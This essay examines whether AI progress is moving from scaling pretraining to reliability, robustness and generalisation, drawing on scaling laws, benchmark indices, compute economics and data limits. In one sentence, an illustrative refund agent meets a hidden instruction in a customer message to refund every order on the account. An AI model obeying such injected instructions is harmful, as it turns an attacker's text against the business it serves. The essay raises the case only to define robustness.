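# Whether AI progress shifts from scale to reliability, robustness and generalisation

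## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train the network to predict text from a very large collection, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. From about 2020, most people in the field credited progress to larger pretraining runs, which used more computing power ("compute"), more data and bigger networks, and cost more. Some researchers argue that this source of progress is running out. They expect the next gains to come from improving models' reliability (being dependable), robustness (being hard to disrupt) and generalisation (handling kinds of problem that are new to them).

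### Three ages

Ilya Sutskever made the best-known version of the argument in November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, left it in 2024 and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. He said AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and that a new age of research was just beginning.

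In the first of these periods, Sutskever said, people tinkered on small machines and looked for interesting results. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped to create in 2012, used two graphics processors (GPUs). The transformer, the design underneath today's language models, used between 8 and 64. Then came GPT-3 and the discovery that results improve predictably with size. Companies liked this because they could expect a better model if they bought more compute and gathered more data, which made it a less risky investment than research. The drawback, Sutskever said, was that everyone began doing the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas.

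He gave two reasons for thinking that period was over. The first was that the supply of text is finite, so pretraining must eventually run out of it. The second was that the scale is already so large that a further hundredfold increase would make a difference without transforming everything. He offered no measurements for the second point, and he conceded that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining, judging by posts on Twitter. He also said his dates were approximate, so strong gains from scaling in 2026 would weaken the claim but not refute it.

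Sutskever still expected compute to matter. He described a return to the age of research, "just with big computers". He thought that a large machine helps to build the best system, but that showing a new idea works doesn't require the largest one. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that a deal with Nvidia will give his company about ten times more compute, and that he said its research was now "worthy of scaling up". The company had released no notable model or paper by then, so outsiders cannot judge whether its ideas are good. But the deal suggests that research and scaling alternate, or overlap, more than the three tidy periods imply.

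### Pretraining, reasoning training and inference compute

To see what is supposed to be running out, it helps to know how developers score pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the fourth. Suppose that was 5%. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, here −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. A better model might have put 10% on "chocolate", for a penalty of 2.3. Do the same for every token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text that the model did not train on, and take the average:

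L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

This average is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.3 means a perplexity of about 10. At that loss, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes scaling laws, under which loss falls predictably as model size, data and compute grow. The relationship is a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Suppose that ten times the compute cuts the loss by a tenth, from 2.0 to 1.8. Cutting it by another tenth, to 1.62, then takes a hundred times the original compute. Each extra unit of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, and this was true even in the best years of scaling. People who say that returns are falling therefore have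 to mean something more: that loss now falls more slowly than the power law predicts, that a lower loss no longer adds much ability, or that nobody can pay for the next factor of ten.

Pretraining loss describes only the raw model and does not depend on the second stage of training, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A good deal of recent progress has come from that second stage. Its most important part is now reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) that relies mostly on problems with checkable answers. In the basic procedure Sutskever described, the model works through a problem in what may be thousands of steps before it reaches a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that one score serves as the training signal for every step. For example, if the model makes sixteen attempts at a programming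 exercise and four pass its automatic tests, training makes the steps in those four more likely and the steps in the other twelve less likely. After enough exercises, the model has learned to work through long chains of thought that tend to reach correct solutions.

Long chains of thought use compute every time the model answers. The compute a trained model uses to answer is called inference compute. Asked for 17 × 24, a model can produce "408" at once or first write out 340 + 68, which takes more tokens but is more likely to give the right answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares extra training to better intuition, and extra inference to more methodical thinking. Developers can therefore put raw resources into at least three places, and a poor return in one need not mean a poor return in the others.

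### Why Sutskever thinks something is missing

His argument starts from the puzzle that models do very well on difficult tests, yet in late 2025 their economic effect seemed to him far smaller than he would expect from their scores. He gave the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second. When the programmer points this out, the model apologises and brings back the first bug, and the two can alternate for some time.

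Sutskever suggested that part of the explanation is how companies choose their reinforcement-learning exercises. They didn't have to choose data for pretraining, because they used all the text they could get. Reinforcement learning needs hand-picked exercises, and a team that wants good scores on release day will, perhaps without meaning to, pick ones that resemble the tests. He illustrated the result with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he said today's models are like a more extreme version of the first.

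Over-practice would matter less if skills carried over well from one task to another, but Sutskever saw poor generalisation as the main problem. Models, he said, "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, with no one scoring each manoeuvre, because the teenager has an inner sense of how the driving is going. The machine learning equivalent is a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. Sutskever expected value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient. He did not think they would close the gap with people, since anything a model can learn with a value function it can also learn without one, more slowly.

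In the interview, Sutskever accepted that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so quickly, in which case a fair comparison with models would count hundreds of millions of years of evolution as training data. But he thought mathematics and programming were far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people show "reliability, robustness, and ability to learn" even there, he argued, they probably just have a better way of learning. He thought he knew something about what it was, but would not discuss it in public. He also allowed that biological neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which would make matching people harder.

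The argument makes it plausible that people need much less practice than models do, but it includes no figure for the gap and no evidence on whether the gap is shrinking. A slow learner with unlimited practice can also still overtake a quick one. Patel put a version of this point to Sutskever, suggesting that developers could keep adding more kinds of exercises until they cover most of what people want done. If that works, progress will keep coming from added resources, and poor generalisation will make it more expensive rather than prevent it. Sutskever expected this approach to fall short. He thought current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", still improving but never producing a system that learns as a person does. He estimated that such a system was 5 to 20 years away.

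### One refund agent, three qualities

Sutskever moved between reliability, robustness and generalisation as if problems with all three had one cause. They may, but the three are still different things to measure, and an example can show how they differ. An online shop uses an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task) to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the shop's policy and then pays or declines the refund.

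Reliability is how consistently an agent handles the same request when it is run repeatedly. For example, a customer wants a refund for a broken kettle, and the shop runs that request ten times. If the agent has a 90% chance of handling it correctly each time, and the runs are independent, the chance that all ten go well is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That is poor performance for a shop with thousands of customers. Reliability also includes how predictable the failures are. If an agent always fails on orders paid by gift card, the shop can send those orders to a member of staff, but it can do much less about failures that follow no pattern.

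A robust agent still makes the right decision when the same request comes in different conditions. The right decision about the kettle stays the same if the customer writes in slang or in anger, if the order database starts returning dates in another format, or if somebody hides an instruction in the message telling the agent to refund every order on the account.

Generalisation to new problem types is the ability to handle a kind of request that the agent has never met. If the agent has already dealt with a broken kettle, another broken kettle or a broken toaster would not be a new type of problem, but a wedding present that three people paid for, one of whom has since closed their account, might be. The line is blurry in practice, because whether a problem is new depends on the model's training data, which outsiders seldom know.

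Researchers have two standard measures that bear on the first of these qualities. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A high pass@10 is enough for someone searching for a mathematical proof, because a proof checker can pick out a correct attempt, but the refund agent needs a high pass@1 because the money is sent before anyone checks.

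The gap between pass@1 and pass@10 helps distinguish a lack of ability from inconsistency. Suppose two models both average 50% at pass@1 over a hundred problems. One always solves the same fifty and never solves the rest, so its pass@10 is also 50%. The other has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so its pass@10 is 99.9%. Only the second model has a reliability problem in the strict sense, because it is able to solve every problem but does not do so consistently. The first lacks the ability to solve fifty of them.

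### Two yardsticks for general ability

To tell whether these qualities are improving faster than everything else, one needs a measure of everything else. Two are in wide use.

The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. It expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can manage, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Human experts first do the tasks to establish how long each one takes. The model then tries each task, about eight times in the original set-up, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The researchers fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon works the same way. If a model has even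 odds of success on a four-hour task, and its odds double whenever the task length halves, its odds are two to one on two-hour tasks and four to one, or 80%, on one-hour tasks. This model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour.

In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) stressed that the horizon measures how much human labour an AI can replace at the stated success rate, not how long the AI can work on its own, as the name might suggest. Models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they manage. The note also warned against treating the figures as precise. An 80% horizon does not quite measure reliability, because the curve pools many tasks. A model that always solves four out of five one-hour tasks and always fails the fifth gets the same 80% as a model that solves each task 80% of the time.

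The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI. Models reach the top of most single benchmarks within one to three years, after which the scores are of little use. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how the index instead combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, on which a model scores higher for doing well on harder benchmarks. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using whatever results exist. For example, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of about 142 scores 78% on a mock competition exam in mathematics and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. The method uses many such pairs of scores to estimate how much harder FrontierMath is.

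*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the index's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and a medium setting of GPT-5 150. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, explains that the method uses no information about dates or compute. If scores rise smoothly over time or suddenly speed up, the method's assumptions are not the cause.

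AI models can become more capable with little change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

### Three statements inside one claim

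With these terms in place, the claim about a shift comes apart into three statements:

1. The returns to raw resources (compute, data and money) fall.
2. Developers move their effort to reliability, robustness and generalisation.
3. From then on, progress takes place mainly in those qualities.

People often combine these ideas as though each led to the next. Sutskever argued mainly that returns from scaling were falling and that generalisation was important. He expected the laboratories' current approach to stall in much the same way at each company, but he did not predict that they would reorganise their work around reliability.

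Laboratories can move effort away from a method even when its returns have not fallen. Raschka wrote in November 2026 that pretraining had never plateaued and had merely become boring, while attention went to reasoning training and to the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools. OpenAI's own figures support his claim that there was no plateau. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A laboratory may turn to a new method because it is cheap and untried, or because customers complain about unreliable agents, even if the old method still works. A forecaster who sees researchers change jobs or budgets shift therefore learns something about where effort is going, but almost nothing about whether the old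 method's returns have fallen.

The returns to pretraining can fall without a fall in the returns to raw resources. By late 2025 Sutskever had heard on Twitter that companies were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. He was reluctant to call that scaling, and asked instead whether it was the most productive use of the compute. But if using ten times the compute for reinforcement learning brings a large and predictable improvement, then adding raw resources still works, whether or not the process is called scaling.

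The last statement is independent of the other two. Laboratories could work hard on reliability for years without improving it. Reliability could also improve without anyone working on it in particular, because better models make fewer mistakes.

There are roughly three views. Sutskever and those who agree with him expect a shift because they think scaling up current methods will not produce models that generalise as people do. Others hold that scale still drives progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the field's many methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. (A better predictor can result from better methods as well as more compute, so a falling loss does not show how much of the improvement is due to scale.) A third view, which fits easily with Pachocki's, is that reliability,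 robustness and generalisation are by-products of general capability and will rise along with it. If so, measures of the three should roughly keep pace with the ECI, whereas in a real shift of the kind described in the third statement, they should rise faster than it does.

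## Why returns from more compute and data were expected to fall

Returns diminish even when the scaling laws hold, so the disagreement was about when the next increase in scale would become too expensive, take too long to build or need more text than exists. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, finds little public evidence that loss has stopped falling as the scaling laws predict, or that models do worse on benchmarks than their compute would predict. But it accepts that each further increase is harder than the last, and most forecasts of a slowdown are based on that difficulty.

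### The power law

The relationship between pretraining loss and compute has this form:

loss = E + A × C^(−a)

C is the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. For example, after "I really like", some people write "chocolate" and others write "cheese". The rest, A × C^(−a), is the reducible loss. A sets its overall size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

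If a laboratory multiplies its compute by k, the reducible loss becomes A × (kC)^(−a), which is k^(−a) times what it was before. Take a = 0.05, the exponent for compute in the scaling-law paper that OpenAI published in 2020. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. To halve it, k^(−0.05) has to equal ½, so k has to be 2^20, or about a million. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) gets the same answer from OpenAI's graph, on which compute rises a millionfold while the loss falls from 6 to 3. (OpenAI's formula had no separate E, so there the whole loss halved.)

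Suppose a $100 million training run reaches a loss of 2.5, of which 1.5 is irreducible, and suppose chips never get cheaper.

| Compute | Cost | Reducible loss | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | $100 million | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 10× | $1 billion | 0.89 | 2.39 |
| 100× | $10 billion | 0.79 | 2.29 |
| 1,000× | $100 billion | 0.71 | 2.21 |
| 1,000,000× | $100 trillion | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Going from $100 million to $1 billion costs an extra $900 million and lowers the loss by 0.11. Going from $10 billion to $100 billion costs an extra $90 billion, a hundred times as much, and lowers the loss by 0.09. The run in the last row would cost roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

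A laboratory therefore has to multiply its compute by the same factor every year to cut the reducible loss by the same percentage every year. If it adds the same amount of compute each year instead, it soon gains very little. Going from one unit to two cuts the reducible loss by 3.4%, but going from ten units to eleven cuts it by only 0.5%. Cheaper chips provide some of the required increase in compute, and growing budgets have to provide the rest.

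Forethought cites an estimate that better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, while compute itself has grown about fourfold a year. But a threefold gain in efficiency changes only the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent, so the next halving still takes a million times as much compute.

### What a small fall in loss can buy

According to Forethought's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.05, a 70-fold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by only 19%, yet each new model was plainly better than the one before.

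Part of the explanation is that the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. For example, a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem might contain ten tokens that depend on real reasoning, while the rest are connecting words and copied symbols. If an old model gives the right token a 5% chance at each of those ten places and a new model gives it 50%, the loss at each place falls from 3.0 to 0.7. This lowers the average loss over the whole solution by only 0.023, which is 1% of an average loss of 2.3. A change that small is easy to miss, even though the new model is much better at solving the problem.

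The commercial value of a model can also grow faster than its scores, so a company can accept very poor returns per dollar on a technical measure if each small improvement opens a much larger market. Forethought suggests that companies paid for such inefficient scaling because there was a lot of room to spend more and the eventual benefits might include replacing much of the world's labour.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expressed the diminishing returns for AI-written computer programs in dollars. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%. The same trend implied only 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. But the record pass rates were already higher than that, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models. The curve was a poor forecast of what models would be able to do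 because it assumed that methods would stay the same. Any argument that infers a slowdown in AI progress directly from the power law has the same problem.

### Money

In 2025 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, estimated when the exponential growth in spending would have to stop, starting from the size and cost of the systems used to train leading models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The leading models of early 2025 were trained on clusters of about 100,000 newer H100s, each cluster costing $4–5 billion including buildings and networking. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 next-generation chips in 2026, for $22–28 billion. From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of a leading training system would grow about 160-fold, or 3.55 times a year.

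Cheaper compute explains only a little of this growth, since a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much each year. Most of it came from budgets, which were rising about 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible. In 2030 it would cost $770 billion, which he thought probably impossible unless AI was a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets level off, compute grows only as fast as its price falls. On his figures, the compute in a training system grows about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050.

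Nesov's view of what investors would pay depended on the size of the market. A product that is mildly useful to everyone in the world earns a technology giant something like $100 billion a year, which can't support a trillion-dollar budget. AI that does a good share of the world's paid work could earn trillions. His forecast assumed no such commercial success, no large gains from scaling up reasoning training and no other major advance, and he did not particularly expect all of these assumptions to hold. One objection was that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink and make compute cheaper. Nesov replied that this would save less than three years out of 22. Another objection was that chips improve because investment in them keeps growing, so even improvement by a factor of 1.4 a year might be too optimistic once budgets level off.

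Spending was still rising steeply in late 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. He thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely in 2027. These totals include ordinary cloud computing and the cost of serving customers, so they are an upper limit on what goes into training.

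Revenue has also grown quickly. Anthropic's current sales, scaled up to a full year, come to $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), so a single AI developer is already close to Nesov's figure for a mildly useful product. However, Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports that the company made a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion, mostly because of computing costs.

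The companies that build the data centres are running short of spare cash. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Fitzgerald puts the total for those three and Microsoft at $62 billion over the past year, down 70%. Further growth will need more borrowing, money from new shareholders or much higher income. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, an August 2026 case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, nevertheless concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth. Nesov's date of about 2029 therefore stands for now, but his condition that AI fall short commercially looks less likely to be met than it did in 2025.

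### Time

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that scaling would also slow because of lead times, the time from planning a project to deploying the model. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see how the resulting products sell and then decide about the next. Each round lasts at least as long as the project's lead time, and bigger projects have longer lead times.

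| A laboratory's investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. At the time, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Lengthening lead times would delay each round of scaling, and the accumulated delays would push the date to around 2035.

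The argument came with exceptions. It concerns a laboratory's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if they took a larger share of that total. Companies can also build data centres faster than usual, as xAI did when it built Colossus in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years. Investors might also find a way to judge returns before a product goes on sale.

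So far the predicted slowdown hasn't appeared. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's spending. That is faster than the 2.2-fold growth from which the forecast started. But there are building delays. According to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies for lower spending than analysts had expected, and said that demand still exceeded supply.

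The argument may be wrong to assume that investors wait for one round to pay off before they commit to the next. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, about half of which falls after 2030. Companies that order this far ahead start long building projects before they know what the current ones will earn. They avoid some of the delay but stand to lose far more if the revenue doesn't arrive.

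### Data

The power law for compute also depends on a growing supply of text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) times the number of tokens. If the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same, both grow with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. If compute keeps growing but the text doesn't, the loss levels off above E.

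Epoch AI estimates that people have written between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public text. The largest published training sets of early 2025 held about 40 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. At that pace, the largest sets would exceed the lower estimate within a year and the upper one in a little over three years.

Nesov expected a worse shortage than such estimates suggested, because developers were moving to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. This saves compute, but making the best use of a given amount of compute then takes more text. The older rule of thumb was 20 tokens per parameter. For a model that uses a very small fraction of its parameters on each token, Nesov estimated 240 tokens per parameter used. A training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which he thought the hardware of 2026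 would allow, would then need 400 trillion tokens, more than all of the unfiltered Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion.

Developers can use the same text more than once. Experiments from 2023 found that up to about five passes over a data set work nearly as well as the same amount of fresh text, and up to about fifteen still help somewhat. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would give the equivalent of 200 trillion, half of what Nesov's 2026 run would need. But those experiments used data sets of less than a trillion tokens. A much larger collection already contains most ideas many times over in different words, so repeating it may stop helping sooner. The scaling laws also assume that new text is similar in quality to the old, but developers have every reason to use the best text first.

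Epoch AI accepts that human text may run out before 2030 but doesn't expect this to stop scaling. Images, audio and video might increase the stock of data tenfold or more, though nobody knows how much a model learns about other tasks from an hour of video. Models can also write their own training material, called synthetic data. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as with programs that have to pass tests. For the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, Epoch AI estimates that tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems led to trillions of tokens of generated solutions. Generating synthetic data takes compute, so a shortage of text becomes a reason to keep spending on compute. But a model generates this data from what it has already learned, which may not include some important abilities.

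The shortage had not stopped pretraining from improving by 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling faster than before. It is unclear how well the substitutes work in fields where answers are much harder to check than in mathematics and programming.

### What a slowdown would delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how much a compute slowdown would hold back AI agents. It started from the observation that the agents' time horizon and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at a steady exponential rate for years. A laboratory uses research compute to train models and to run experiments that lead to better methods.

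Write Y for the time horizon, C for training compute, X for experimental compute and M for the quality of methods, where M = 3 means that each unit of compute does the work of three. The first assumption is that the horizon depends only on the product of methods and training compute:

Y = F(M × C)

The second is that experiments improve methods at this rate:

dM/dt ∝ M^(1−β) × X^λ

Here λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by M shows that the growth rate of methods is proportional to M^(−β) × X^λ. That can stay constant only if the two factors offset each other, which requires methods to grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, it follows that

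growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where ε is how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when methods stay the same. They estimate ε at 0.454, so ten times the training compute with unchanged methods makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. Using a separate estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, ten times the total research compute makes it about 7.7 times longer, because better methods come with it. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves as well.

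The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030. Compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under the forecast, an AI that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that succeeds 80% of the time on such tasks arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. This delay is longer because the tasks an AI can complete 80% of the time are always shorter than those it can complete half the time, so more of the progress towards month-long tasks happens after the slowdown begins.

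That result counts against the expectation that progress will shift to reliability as scaling slows. In this model, slower scaling most delays the milestones with higher success rates, because finding better methods also requires compute for experiments. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, which rules out a software-only singularity, where AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without extra hardware. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI researchers whose numbers and abilities grow quickly could make a much larger difference.

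The evidence for a constant ε is also limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in compute but use the same methods. A straight line on logarithmic axes fits well, with some levelling off at the top. If the levelling off is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week time horizon at 50% success would arrive seven years late instead of two.

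Spending figures for late 2026 can't test these delays, because the forecast slowdown is still more than a year away, but they show that it hasn't come early. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. He finds that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. Both figures include the cost of serving customers, which the model leaves out.

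### The case for growth to 2030

Epoch AI also published the best-known case that scaling can continue. *AI in 2030* extrapolates from the growth in training compute, which rose four- to fivefold a year from 2010 onwards, through several changes in what people trained and how. If the trend continued, a training run in 2030 would use about 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times as much as the largest of 2025, on hardware costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Revenue at AI companies was growing about threefold a year and at that rate would reach a similar size before 2030, so investors could see some return at each stage before paying for the next. According to the report, developers can overcome the shortages of power, chips and data, and investment is the largest uncertainty.

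In a conversation that Epoch AI published in 2025, its researchers Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman expected training compute to grow more slowly, but still thought 10^29 FLOP likely by 2030. Edelman said that fivefold annual growth in training compute had relied partly on longer and longer training runs. She expected runs to stop getting longer, because a run that starts later benefits from better chips and methods, and companies don't want to wait half a year before they can begin turning a model into a product. Without longer runs, training compute would grow about 2.5- to 3-fold a year. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, xAI's Grok 4 of mid-2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so reaching 10^29 by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 2.6-fold a year, which is within that range.

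Several of the inputs were on or above the projected path in late 2026. Epoch AI had forecast that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.3-fold a year. It estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT set off a rush for chips. The evidence for any further slowing since then is not statistically significant. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, while the projection required a threefold rise. The size of the largest training runs is much harder to check because Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025, so nobody outside the laboratories can say whether training runs are on schedule to reach 10^29 operations.

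Towards the end of the decade, AI companies may still reach a limit on how fast they can increase their compute. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Such companies were growing their compute about fourfold a year while the world's supply grew threefold, so their share was rising. At those rates, two companies that start with 20% would have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

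This puts the slowdown at roughly the date Nesov chose, and on the same condition. But Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop in 2029. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips for years, each generation of chips would improve on the last, and researchers could still find better ways to use a fixed amount of compute.

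## What happened to the returns between 2024 and late 2026

### Orion and GPT-4.5

Reports that scaling had begun to disappoint appeared a year before Sutskever's interview. In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some of the company's researchers thought it was not reliably better at coding. Within days, Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal hopes, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat the previous model by less than its size and cost seemed to justify. Sutskever told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there is no wall".

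The reporters relied on anonymous employees, who were comparing unfinished models with what they had hoped for. People can be disappointed even if the scaling law holds exactly, because the law predicts only how far the loss will fall. Nobody had a formula for how useful the resulting model would be.

Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, responded in December 2024 with the essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* They thought it was too early to declare model scaling dead. Industry leaders had abruptly switched from promising bigger models to promising more inference compute, and the three saw this as a reason to distrust those leaders' forecasts in either direction. They expected inference compute to help most in fields with clear right answers, such as mathematics and coding, and were unsure how much it would help elsewhere. They also argued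 that AI's economic effects depend more on product development and adoption than on what models can do.

They were right that it was too early for a verdict, and right about mathematics. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of problems.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access, estimated that it used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and found it a little better at everything. GPT-4.5 cost thirty times as much as GPT-4o per input token. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, GPT-4o scored 9%, GPT-4.5 scored 37%, and o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model, scored 87%. Many commentators concluded that scaling up pretraining no longer brought much improvement. Less than six months after launching GPT-4.5,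 OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that GPT-5 would replace it in ChatGPT.

The AIME scores do not support that conclusion. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, still got about four times as many problems right as GPT-4o. The scores show that reasoning training improved mathematical performance more, and for much less money, but pretraining could still have been improving at its usual rate. Outsiders needed the loss to check whether it was, and OpenAI kept the loss secret until November 2026.

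### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured them all on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. Private code suits this purpose because later models may have trained on any public text and could partly recite it. Code is more predictable than prose, so these losses are much lower than the 2.0 or 2.5 in a typical textbook example.

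overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists others. The last column gives the corresponding perplexity.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
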